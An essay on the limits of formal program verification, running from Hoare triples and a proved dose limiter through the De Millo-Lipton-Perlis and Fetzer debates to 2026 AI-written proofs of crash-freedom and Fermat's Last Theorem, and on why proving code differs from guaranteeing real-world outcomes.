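# The Gap Between Proving Properties of Code and Guaranteeing Outcomes in the World

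## What a proof about a program establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets a formal specification. A program is a text, a list of instructions in a programming language. A specification is a statement in logic of what that program must do or must never do. Most programmers rely instead on testing, in which they run the program on some inputs and check the results, so they learn only about those inputs. A proof covers every input. Proofs have historically taken far more labour than tests, so people have mostly kept them for code where a mistake would have serious consequences. The university course notes *What is verification?* list among the successes a C compiler, an operating-system core that runs in helicopters, and cryptographic code in the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

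In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people cannot come to trust program proofs the way mathematicians trust theorems. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave. These arguments are now relevant to AI because some researchers hope to build an AI system that they could prove is safe.

### Hoare triples

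Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace the idea of proving programs correct to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing took a small program that computes factorials by repeated addition and attached assertions to points in it, each a claim about what the variables hold at that point. Someone could then check the assertions one at a time, and the correctness of the whole program would follow. Turing also wanted the programmer to name a quantity that keeps shrinking as the program runs, to show that the program eventually stops. Robert Floyd turned assertions into a fully formal method for flowcharts in 1967. Two years later, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare adapted the method to programs written as text.

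Hoare's unit of reasoning now goes by the name of Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

Here C is a program, P is a condition on its variables before it runs (the precondition) and Q is a condition on them afterwards (the postcondition). The triple means that if P holds at the start and C finishes, Q holds at the end. *Background reading on Hoare Logic* (Gordon, 2016) gives the example {X = 1} X := X + 1 {X = 2}, where ":=" means "takes the value of".

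A triple covers only runs in which C finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every triple, even one whose postcondition is a contradiction. Hamlen (2024) uses this example to teach the subject in *Axiomatic Semantics*. Computer scientists call a proof of the triple alone a proof of partial correctness, and use the term total correctness when they have also proved that the program stops.

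### A dose limiter, proved in full

Suppose a medical pump receives a request for a dose x, and must never deliver more than a limit L. Three lines of code will do it:

```
if x > L
then x := L
else skip
```

The instruction "skip" does nothing. The triple to prove is {true} program {x ≤ L}. The precondition "true" holds for any starting values of x and L, so the claim is that x always ends up at or below L.

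The proof needs four rules. The assignment rule is

{Q with e in place of v} v := e {Q}

The condition that must hold before an assignment v := e is the condition wanted afterwards, with e substituted for v. Many people find this backwards. Gordon shows that the more natural-looking forward version would let one prove that X is still 0 after X := 1.

The skip rule is just {Q} skip {Q}. The rule of consequence lets a stronger precondition replace a weaker one: from P ⇒ P′ and {P′} C {Q}, conclude {P} C {Q}. Last comes the conditional rule:

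from {P and b} C₁ {Q} and {P and not b} C₂ {Q}, conclude {P} if b then C₁ else C₂ {Q}

We prove each branch separately, and in each branch we may use the result of the test b. Hamlen reaches this rule after two failed ones, using the program `if x ≤ 0 then x := 0 else skip`, which is nearly the mirror image of the limiter. With a rule that checks only one branch, we can "prove" that x always ends at 0, which is false if x starts at 5. A rule that checks both branches but ignores the result of the test never lets us prove anything false, but it is too weak to show that x ends at 0 or above, because it gives us no information about x in the skip branch.

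With the rules in hand, the whole proof takes seven lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {L ≤ L} x := L {x ≤ L} | assignment rule, with L in place of x |
| 2 | (true and x > L) ⇒ L ≤ L | arithmetic |
| 3 | {true and x > L} x := L {x ≤ L} | consequence, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | {x ≤ L} skip {x ≤ L} | skip rule |
| 5 | (true and not x > L) ⇒ x ≤ L | arithmetic |
| 6 | {true and not x > L} skip {x ≤ L} | consequence, from lines 4 and 5 |
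| 7 | {true} if x > L then x := L else skip {x ≤ L} | conditional rule, from lines 3 and 6 |

The program has no loop, so it also stops, and total correctness comes for free.

Line 7 is a real guarantee, but a narrower one than a hospital might suppose. The same rules prove the same triple for programs that nobody would want in a pump. The single instruction x := L satisfies it, and gives every patient the maximum dose. So does L := x, which raises the limit to meet the request: the assignment rule turns x ≤ L into x ≤ x, and that is always true. Both proofs are flawless. The fault lies in the specification, which never required the program to respect small requests or to leave the limit alone. A better one gives names to the starting values:

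{x = a and L = b} C {x = min(a, b) and L = b}

The letters a and b appear only in the conditions, not in the program, and are used to compare the state after the program runs with the state before. The three-line limiter meets this stronger specification, and the two impostors fail it. The formula still doesn't cover whether b is a safe limit for the patient.

### The machine in the proof

Line 5 is the step from "x is not greater than L" to "x is at most L". This step is valid for whole numbers, but processors usually handle fractions in a format called floating point, which includes a special value, "not a number", for the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any "greater than" or "at most" comparison with that value is false. If x holds it, the test x > L fails, the program skips, and x ≤ L is false at the end. The proof is correct for a machine whose variables hold whole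 numbers, but the pump uses a different kind of machine.

The proof is about an abstract machine, a mathematical model of a computer. In the model for the limiter, a variable holds a number, an assignment changes one variable and leaves the others unchanged, and memory never decays. Hoare was explicit that such a model involves choices. A real computer has a largest number, and designers can decide in different ways what happens beyond it. He illustrated three conventions with a toy machine that can represent only 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under "strict interpretation", the sum 2 + 2 has no result and the program never completes. With a "firm boundary" the answer is 3, and under "modulo arithmetic" the count wraps round and the answer is 0. If a pump program added up the day's doses on a wrap-around machine and compared the total with L, a large enough overdose would register as a small total.

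Hoare proposed writing the chosen convention as an axiom, so that anyone moving the program to another computer could see what the proof relied on. The properties in the theorem then hold on any machine that satisfies the axioms, but may fail on others. Hoare also saw that one could prove properties of the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) and of the logic of the hardware circuits. With all these proofs done, Hoare wrote, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

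### Checkers and what they leave to trust

The seven-line table is a formal proof, a sequence of lines in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. In ordinary proofs, mathematicians skip routine steps and rely on the reader's training. In a formal proof, as Hales defines it in *Formal Proof*, someone or something has checked every inference back to the axioms, with no appeal to intuition. This makes formal proofs long. Hales mentions a calculation that it takes more than four trillion primitive symbols to write the number 1 in one famous foundation for mathematics. Practical systems are far more compact, but their proofs still have too many steps for a human reader.

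People check proofs with a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows the rules. A checker can be quite small. HOL Light, the one Hales describes, rests on ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. No one needs to trust the person, search program or AI that produced the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

The checker establishes whether the statement has a proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean, a widely used proof system, cannot determine whether the statement is the intended one. It recommends stricter checks when a proof may be deceptive, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. A person writes the theorem statement separately in a trusted file, a tool confirms that the submitted proof is of that exact statement, and several independently written checkers verify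 the proof. This process still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that the trusted file contains no mistakes.

These are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a proof to apply but that the proof does not cover. Its size depends on what one wants to conclude. According to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, believing a theorem about a program in Lean requires trusting only the kernel, the core component that checks proofs. Believing that the compiled program will behave as the theorem describes also requires trusting the compiler. Believing this of a hospital device that runs the program requires trusting the processor too.

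Bugs do turn up in the parts of a program that a proof doesn't cover. *What is verification?* cites a study of C compilers in which the testers found bugs in every one, including CompCert, the verified compiler. The bugs in CompCert were in the front end, which nobody had verified at that time, and the testers found no errors in code generation. This is decent evidence that the proof kept bugs out of the code it covered.

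John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who had been writing about program proofs since the early 1960s, took a relaxed view of these gaps. His unpublished question-and-answer draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), lists ways a verified program can still go wrong. The machine may break down, the manual may describe the machine incorrectly, the compiler or proof checker may contain a mistake, or the formal specification may not describe what the customer wanted. McCarthy remarked that programmers would be much better off if machine failure were the usual reason for programs to miss their specifications.

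### McCarthy's control tower

Everything so far concerns programs that take in numbers and produce numbers. The more original part of McCarthy's draft is about programs that act on the world, with the example of a program that does some of the work of an airport control tower.

The program can detect a request to land, whether an airplane has landed and cleared the runway, whether an airplane is too close to the one ahead, and whether a pilot has properly acknowledged an instruction. It can send messages that clear a pilot to land, tell a pilot to follow a particular airplane, or tell a pilot to slow down. Its task is to put the arriving airplanes in order and clear each one to land only after the previous one has landed and left the runway.

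A control tower program can have two kinds of specification. An input-output specification relates only the program's inputs, outputs and internal data. For example, it might require that the program never send a landing clearance while its stored record shows the runway as occupied. Whether the program meets that requirement is a purely mathematical question, which we can settle from the program text and the properties of the programming language. An accomplishment specification concerns what the program brings about, and the obvious one here is that the airplanes land safely.

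McCarthy first called these "illocutionary" and "perlocutionary" specifications, after the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who distinguished commanding someone to do something from getting them to do it. The plainer names come from *Elephant 2000* (McCarthy 1990), a proposal for a programming language whose inputs and outputs are speech acts such as questions, offers and promises.

No amount of study of the program text will show that the airplanes land safely. McCarthy names what else has to be true:

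- The sensors must correctly detect where the airplanes are. Otherwise the record can have the runway as clear while an airplane is standing on it.
- The radio must carry the messages.
- The pilots must obey them.
- The airplanes must work, since a pilot with failed brakes cannot clear the runway however willing.
- There must be no airplanes about that are not using the system at all.

A designer can weaken some of the assumptions a proof depends on. Because the program can detect a missing acknowledgement, it can repeat an instruction or hold back the next airplane, so the proof no longer has to assume a perfect radio. It still has to assume that pilots follow the instructions they acknowledge, and a pilot may reply correctly and then turn the wrong way.

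McCarthy's suggestion was to gather such assumptions into a theory of the world and to reason from that. The relation between the two specifications is then an inference:

```
I   The program meets its input-output specification.
W   The theory of the world is true.
    (I and W) ⇒ A
    ---------------------------------------------
A   The airplanes land safely.
```

A proof about the program establishes I. If someone has stated W precisely enough, mathematicians may also be able to prove the implication that, given these sensor errors, braking distances and pilot responses, clearances in this order keep the airplanes apart. W itself is an empirical claim, because people learn about sensors, brakes and pilots by observing them, and what they learn is approximate and open to correction. If two airplanes collide even though I holds and the implication is valid, then W was false.

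McCarthy did not think this created a special problem for program verification. In so far as verification uses theories of the world, he considered it "just another branch of applied mathematics", with the same philosophical problems as the rest. He held that the landing program's success is a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and airplanes behave. That seems logically right, but it makes the result depend heavily on the theory. Engineers have good mathematics for how an airplane slows on a wet runway, but for a tired pilot who half hears an instruction they have statistics at best, and a proof that assumes pilots obey does not show that they will. In the same draft, McCarthy gives the goal of program verification as doing away with testing on cases. That is a reasonable hope for I, but trials and observation remain the only way to find out whether W holds.

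### The chain from intention to outcome

Between what someone wants and what eventually happens there are several steps, and a proof about a program concerns one of them.

intention → specification → **code** → machine → environment → outcome

The table follows the chain for the pump.

| Link | What has to be true | Does the program proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | The formula rules out what the doctors wanted to rule out, such as a program that raises L | No |
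| Specification to code | Every run of the code on the abstract machine satisfies the formula | Yes |
| Code to machine | The pump's processor executes the code as the abstract machine would | No, though separate proofs about the compiler and the circuit design can cover part of it |
| Machine to environment | When x is 5, five millilitres go down the tube | No |
| Environment to outcome | The patient tolerates that dose of that drug | No, though one can prove what follows if a theory of the patient is true |

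The uncovered links differ in how much of them mathematics could cover. A compiler is a program and a circuit design is a formal object, so proofs can cover both, up to the physical chip. Further proofs are possible using a model of the pump's motor or of the patient, but each is conditional on that model. The link from intention to specification is harder because a proof needs a formal statement at both ends, and an intention is not a formal statement. Someone has to read the formula and judge whether it is what they meant.

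## The argument that program proofs cannot earn belief

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that formal verification is "bound to fail". People verify a program to become more confident that it works. According to the paper, confidence in a mathematical proof comes from a community of mathematicians who read and judge it, and proofs about programs would never have such readers.

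The paper still divides computer scientists. Donaldson (2010) reported that Moshe Vardi, editor-in-chief of the journal that had published it, thought it looked rather misguided after thirty years. Lipton (2019) wrote that when the Harvard logician Harry Lewis planned to include it in an anthology of 46 classic papers, a colleague objected that it was "a polemical overreach", which Lipton used as the title of his post. The paper is polemical and funny, but it also contains several separate arguments, some of which have lasted much better than others.

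### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the fatal flaw only eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues collected cases like this to show how little a written proof settles by itself. In their best example, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had every reason to find the other's mistake, neither could. Then a third group produced a new proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

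DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argue that confidence in a proof comes from a long series of filters. A mathematician with a new proof describes it to colleagues and reconsiders if they are unmoved. If they are interested, a draft circulates, referees read it, and then a journal's readers do. People who accept the result restate it in their own terms and often find other proofs. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of one law of number theory, and by 1979 mathematicians knew of more than fifty. Others generalise the theorem, use it in larger proofs or connect it with another branch of mathematics. An error can surface at any of these stages. A version of the paper presented in 1977 gave the example of forcing, a technique in set theory that Paul Cohen announced in 1964. Very few logicians believed Cohen's proofs at first, but by 1976 graduate students were routinely learning the technique.

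De Millo and colleagues did not think any of this could happen to a program verification. Important theorems tend to be short enough to say aloud, but a theorem stating that a payroll program is correct would be much longer. They noted that the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates, with different ones for uphill and downhill. The proof would be a very long chain of simple substitutions, with no ideas that anyone would want to use elsewhere. Some supporters of verification had proposed teams of "grunt mathematicians" to check such chains. The three took this as a sign that automation was far off.

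In their view, even automation would not help. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns several hours later to a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will ever read those lines, so the programmer can only take them on blind faith.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who himself worked on program proofs, replied in a letter to the journal later that year. He argued that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that mathematicians don't settle the matter by a vote. He was right about truth, but the paper was mostly about belief. It accepted that when mathematicians call a theorem true, they mean that someone could in principle derive it formally, and it asked how anyone becomes confident of that when nobody has written the derivation down.

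McCarthy's reply addresses belief more directly. He said the plan had always been for computers to check these proofs, not people. A proof checker applies the same rules to line 19,000 as to line 1, so it doesn't skip lines as a tired reader does. This is also why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is happy to let AI models write the proofs. If a proof fails the check, the model has to try again.

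Trusting the checker need not be blind faith, because a checker can be small enough for people to read. They can write a second one independently, run both on thousands of proofs, and publish any fault they find. So the checker can get the scrutiny that the 20,000 lines never will, and people's confidence in it can extend to every proof it accepts. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan came to a similar view in 2009. They agreed that people develop proofs and programs socially, but denied that formal verification stands in the way and wanted it to make the collaboration easier. DeMillo and colleagues had been more hopeful in the 1977 version of their paper, where they wrote that social mechanisms could make program verification more like real mathematics. In the famous version two years later, they wrote that no comparable process could take place.

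One part of the complaint holds even with a good proof checker. Mathematicians value a proof for showing them why a theorem is true, but when a machine approves a 20,000-line proof, they learn only that the theorem is true.

### From a wish to a formula

The paper also makes a logical objection, unrelated to readers, that the step from what people want to a formal text can't itself be formal. De Millo and colleagues thought this self-evident and were distressed to learn that others disputed it.

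McCarthy did not dispute it, and counted a wrong specification among the ways a verified program can fail. Defenders of verification can fairly answer that testing has the same weakness, since a tester also needs some idea of the right result. They can add that a specification is often much shorter than the program. A specification for sorting need only require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A reader can judge that specification in a minute, even if the sorting program runs to hundreds of lines.

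This answer helps less the longer the specification is relative to the program. De Millo and colleagues wrote that the specification of a real system is often about as large as the system itself. The specifications of an operating system fill volumes, and nobody believes they are complete. If the specification is as long as the code, a reader who misses mistakes in the code will probably miss mistakes in the specification too.

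A related argument, which deserves more attention, is that proving a program agrees with its specification is useful only if the two are independent, so that each can expose errors in the other. In practice they don't stay independent, because when a program fails, the programmer either uses the specification to repair it or changes the specification based on what the program does.

The dose limiter shows how this could go wrong. Suppose someone has written L := x and tries to prove the stronger specification, which forbids changing the limit. The proof fails, and the quickest fix is to weaken the postcondition to x ≤ L. The proof then succeeds, but the pump's code still changes the limit.

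De Millo and colleagues thought it would be absurd to stop revising specifications. Comparing two descriptions of the same task still reveals slips when one person wrote both, as in double-entry bookkeeping, but it no longer reveals a misunderstanding that went into both. This limitation matters more when a single AI model formalises the code, chooses the properties and writes the proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a run of this kind, in which an Anthropic engineer had a Claude model formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus considered it excellent bug-finding but did not think it established whether the code was correct.

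### Whether small proofs add up to large ones

Supporters of verification in the 1970s had proofs for small algorithms, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and expected to verify large systems by combining many small proofs. De Millo and colleagues called this the only "really fetching" defence of verification, then attacked it at length. They argued that verification does not scale up this way, just as looking after a sleeping child for an hour does not scale up to raising a family of ten.

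They had several reasons. By one estimate, more than half the code in a production system consisted of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. A billing system's specification may change daily, whereas an algorithm's can stay fixed for centuries. Changing one line can wreck a large program in ways nobody predicts, so they saw no reason to believe that a proof would carry over even to a program that differed by one line. They also cited a result about the length of formal reasoning, which showed that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in one simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons.

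The claim that big proofs need not be sums of small ones is too strong logically. The conditional rule used for the dose limiter builds the proof of a whole program from separate proofs of its branches. If a programmer rewrites one branch and proves the same triple for it, the proof of the other branch still holds. The same is true of larger components, if someone has stated what each must do. The three were right that programmers mostly don't state this, and that somebody has to redo the affected proofs after every change. The universe-sized computer is less worrying than it sounds, because it would have to decide every formula up to that length, including the most awkward ones. Someone verifying a program has a particular formula to prove, about code that its programmer had some reason to expect to work.

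### The *Titanic* effect

De Millo and colleagues feared that success would do harm too. Designers who come to feel that a structure is provably right tend to remove the redundancies they had added because they didn't fully understand it. Any failure is then massive and uncontrolled. The three called this the *Titanic* effect. They already saw signs of it in the notes on Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Euclid made no special provision for handling errors, on the ground that "Runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs."

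They also claimed that the severity of a failure is proportional to the designer's belief that it cannot happen. Their evidence for this law, one language manual and a shipwreck, is thin, but the mechanism is plausible. Once somebody has proved x ≤ L, a flow sensor that stops the pump's motor above the limit looks redundant. But that proof assumed whole numbers, and on a processor where x can hold the special value "not a number", the sensor might be all that protects the patient. The reasonable response is to keep the sensor, which a hospital can do while still using formal verification.

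In any case, they did not expect the danger to arise. They argued that real programs are complex human artifacts, and that any artifact of sufficient size and complexity is imperfect. So the programmer would see "NOT VERIFIED", make a change, and see "NOT VERIFIED" again. "The message will never read 'VERIFIED,'" they predicted. That conclusion does not follow, because a proof shows only that a program meets a particular specification, and a program can do that while being imperfect in other ways.

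### The proofs of October 2026

CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4 had falsified the prediction before AI models began writing proofs, but both took great effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the seL4 effort at 20 person-years. It also describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

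The researchers started from fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on enormous numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software, using small test programs that pass each input to a library. The researchers automatically converted these test programs into formal specifications, which require that no input crash the program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).

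Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs for Rocq, a proof system with its own checker (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or some 33 lines per instruction. That is about thirty times the 20,000 lines that De Millo and colleagues thought absurdly long for a verification.

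Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, in a widely used library for reading XML files. For some libraries, the proof came only after Claude had patched the code. The cycle of "NOT VERIFIED", change and retry therefore happened much as the three had pictured it, except that it ended. These were ordinary working libraries, the kind of code they had described as full of patches and bandages.

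The theorem has limits, and the researchers stated them.

| What the theorem covers | A case it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Code compiled for RISC-V, one family of processors | The same library on the x86 chip in an ordinary laptop |
| A program running as a single thread | Two threads that change the same memory at once |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | A larger file |
| Code combined into one file in advance | A component that the system loads while the program runs |
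| Hardware that behaves as modelled | A memory cell that loses its value |
| The 239 entry points | Functions that no test program calls |

Some of these limits will ease. Eight days after the announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V and much more common. Both projects prove properties of compiled code, so neither has to assume that the compiler is correct.

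Another limitation is the choice of property. "Does not crash" is the same requirement for every program, so nobody had to write a specification for each of 123 libraries. The project reached its scale largely by avoiding the specifications of real systems, which De Millo and colleagues had said are immense and peculiar. But a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns errors of this kind, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. These errors rarely set off the failures that automated tools detect.

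Part of the October work did go further. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, meets the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed on roughly 850 programs, all of them known edge cases. The proof could not have found those differences because it related the new interpreter to the formal account, not to CPython itself. The informal step that De Millo and colleagues insisted on remained, and the researchers handled it by testing.

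### Length and automation

The 1979 paper was right that verifications would be enormous, but wrong to infer that they would therefore be worthless, and wrong that automation was "out of the question". Mathematics has since produced an even more extreme case. De Millo and colleagues mentioned that Cauchy, Lamé and Kummer had each at some time believed they had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and they quoted an estimate that a formal demonstration of a different conjecture would take two thousand pages, even taking set theory and elementary analysis for granted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

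Mathematicians already believed Fermat's Last Theorem because they had spent months carefully checking Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof in the 1990s and had used it for decades since. The compiled code of a compression library has no such history, so its checked proof has to supply most of the confidence that the code is correct.

The alternative to proof that De Millo and colleagues favoured has also become weaker. They wanted programmers to gain confidence as engineers do, by reusing designs that have worked and having more people read the code. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes much of the new interest in verification to AI agents, which write programs that people no longer fully understand. The fact that nobody reads proofs is a weak objection to them if nobody reads the programs either.

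### What "verified" tells a user

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues asked what a programmer knows when a verifier correctly reports "VERIFIED", and nothing since has overturned their answer. The programmer knows that the program is formally correct, but not how dependable or safe it is, within what limits it works, or what happens beyond those limits.

The compression program lean-zip illustrates this argument. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. A pair of programs that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The blogger kirancodes, in *log who watches the watchers*, set a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip over a weekend. More than 105 million runs turned up no memory faults in the verified code but exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support software that the program runs on.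 That overflow could crash a user's machine even though it is outside the verified code.

Proof-checking software can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, showed Lean displaying its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The fault was in a routine that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel's logic, and Lean's developers have fixed it. The bug is a reason to follow the Lean manual's advice and run several independent checkers on any proof that matters.

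Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to say which properties of which program someone has verified. His reason resembles the 1979 argument. When researchers announced that CompCert or seL4 was verified, others could assume that the theorems were worth having, because the work had taken years, reputations depended on it, reviewers had gone through it, and other groups had built on the result. Even so, both systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the volume of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, and reviewers can't keep up. On this account, a social process supported confidence in verified software all along, though people applied it to the definitions and theorem statements rather than to the lines of proof.

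That is also where the human labour now goes. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise a proof from a research paper. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, its report on the work, says that most of the human effort went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. They compared each formal statement with its intended meaning by eye, reading the Lean text beside an English version. For a full cryptographic protocol, this can mean auditing a thousand lines. A few determined people can do that, tedious as it is, and argue about what they find, but nobody is going to do it with 180 million lines of Rocq.

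## The argument that proof cannot reach a physical machine

In September 1988 the journal that had published De Millo, Lipton and Perlis printed a second attack on formal verification, *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988). James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, agreed with their conclusion but not their reasoning. He thought they had confused formal proofs with the proof sketches that mathematicians publish. Readers help decide whether a sketch could become a formal proof, but a formal proof is valid or invalid no matter who reads it. Fetzer's own objection applies even to a flawless proof that everyone has checked.

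### From algorithms to running programs

Fetzer's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An algorithm is a logical structure, so a deductive proof can establish its properties conclusively.
2. A program that a computer can run is a causal model of an algorithm. Once someone loads it into a machine, it helps to bring about physical events.
3. People can learn how a causal system behaves only from experience, so their knowledge of it is always somewhat uncertain.
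4. A guarantee of a program's performance is a claim about how a causal system will behave.
5. Therefore no deductive proof can guarantee a program's performance.

He thought program verification rested on an equivocation, because people use the word "program" both for a mathematical object and for something that runs on a machine. They prove a property of the first and then claim it for the second.

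A proof about the dose limiter's code applies to the pump only if the pump's processor behaves like the abstract machine. That processor is a physical object that may have a manufacturing fault or break tomorrow. People can collect evidence that it behaves as assumed, but they can't derive this from the rules of Hoare's logic.

Fetzer's terms for this difference, quoted by the logician Jon Barwise in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), are "absolute" and "relative" verification. Verification can be absolute and conclusive when it concerns only abstract entities, but it is relative when it concerns physical things, because it then depends on premises that might be false. A further proof about the compiler or the circuit design doesn't remove this dependence, since it replaces one premise about the machine with another at a lower level.

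Fetzer also asked "How do we verify the verifiers?" (quoted in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, 2016) and saw the start of a regress. A proof checker can get close human scrutiny, and McCarthy suggested also having it check a proof of its own correctness. He admitted that self-checking isn't conclusive, but thought a bug was unlikely to be exactly the kind that makes a verifier wrongly approve itself. These answers deal well enough with the regress, but the verifier still runs on a physical machine.

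### Whether anyone had promised certainty

If "guarantee" means certainty, the argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny. The argument still infuriated many computer scientists. William Rapaport's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) lists fourteen letters and a commentary that the journal printed in response during 1989.

The angriest letter was *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), in which ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and rebuked the editors for publishing it. The editor-in-chief replied that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that Fetzer had revised it four times. The signers' main charge was that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since he had cited nobody who claimed absolute certainty about what a program would do on real hardware,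 and researchers had often written about the limits of their proofs.

They also caught Fetzer in an error. He had written that programs in assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions, do not lend themselves to verification. He conceded that the sentence might be "literally false", and the October 2026 proofs about compiled code show that it was. But correcting it doesn't affect his argument, because a proof about machine instructions is still a proof about a model of the processor.

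Fetzer answered the straw-man charge by saying that he was attacking Hoare. He had quoted a passage from Hoare's 1969 paper, which called programming an exact science because one can in principle discover all the consequences of executing a program from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, later noticed that Fetzer had left words out of the quotation. Hoare had written of executing the program "in any given environment". Barwise had copied the shortened version without checking the original, and admitted this in print.

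Dudley found a second case in Fetzer's quotation from a 1986 article, where Hoare called computers mathematical machines and programs mathematical expressions. Hoare began the next paragraph with "HOWEVER" and admitted that "Nothing is as I have described it". He had also made an exception for the reliability of the electronics in his 1969 paper, so he is a poor example of someone who had forgotten about hardware.

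Yet the charge of overconfidence had some basis. Charlie Martin, a computer scientist at Duke University who argued with Fetzer on the Usenet discussion network in early 1990, supplied evidence for both sides. In the thread *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), Martin quoted a 1985 chapter by Donald Good, one of the ten signatories, which listed hardware failure among the reasons a proved program might misbehave and warned that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes". A 1982 textbook had made the same point. Martin complained that Fetzer's discovery was as widely known as the fact that ice melts. But he also reported that Hoare had said in print that a proved program no longer needs tests, a claim Martin called folly.

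Researchers have continued to make loose claims of this kind. In an overview of a large American research project on specification, its leaders wrote that whatever people prove about a program "will actually hold when the program runs". The blogger egdaylight objected. One can read the statement charitably as a claim about compiled code, relative to a model of the processor. But it doesn't mention the processor, and a reader outside the field would take it as the promise that Fetzer said nobody could keep.

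### Fetzer's eight theses

Fetzer's considered position was much milder than his abstract, which ended with "not even a theoretical possibility". On 26 February 1990 he posted *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (Fetzer, 1990), in which he judged eight theses separately.

| | Thesis | Fetzer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Formal proofs of correctness can give an absolute, conclusive guarantee of performance | False |
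| T2 | They can give only relative, inconclusive evidence about performance | True |
| T3 | They should be the only method for assessing software reliability | False |
| T4 | They should be the principal method | False |
| T5 | They should be one method among several | True |
| T6 | Verifying a program always requires a formal proof | False |
| T7 | It always requires a proof sketch | Open to debate |
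| T8 | It always requires deductive reasoning | True |

He said that the original article was about T1 and T2. Accepting T2 and T5 means treating proofs as evidence to be used alongside other methods, which is close to what the ten signatories believed. According to Fetzer, two of them, Mark Ardis and David Gries, disowned a thesis much like T4 when he debated them at a conference that year. After weeks of insults on both sides, Martin replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it".

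Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois objected in the same thread that T1 and T2 don't exhaust the possibilities. He wrote that nothing gives an absolute guarantee of performance, and certainly not testing. But "inconclusive" suggests that one learns nothing definite from a proof, when one learns that the program is free of simple coding errors. Johnson was right about the word, because a proof of the dose limiter conclusively rules out one source of overdoses, a mistake in those three lines, even though it leaves others open. "Inconclusive" describes the prediction about the pump as a whole, so it hides how much of the uncertainty the proof has removed.

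Johnson then gave an example that turned out to be flawed. He had heard that an X-ray machine had killed patients by emitting too much power after an operator mistyped a number. He would have put a check in the one routine that turns on the power, so that the program could never request a fatal amount. The processor's "less than" operation might fail, but that was much less likely than a typing mistake.

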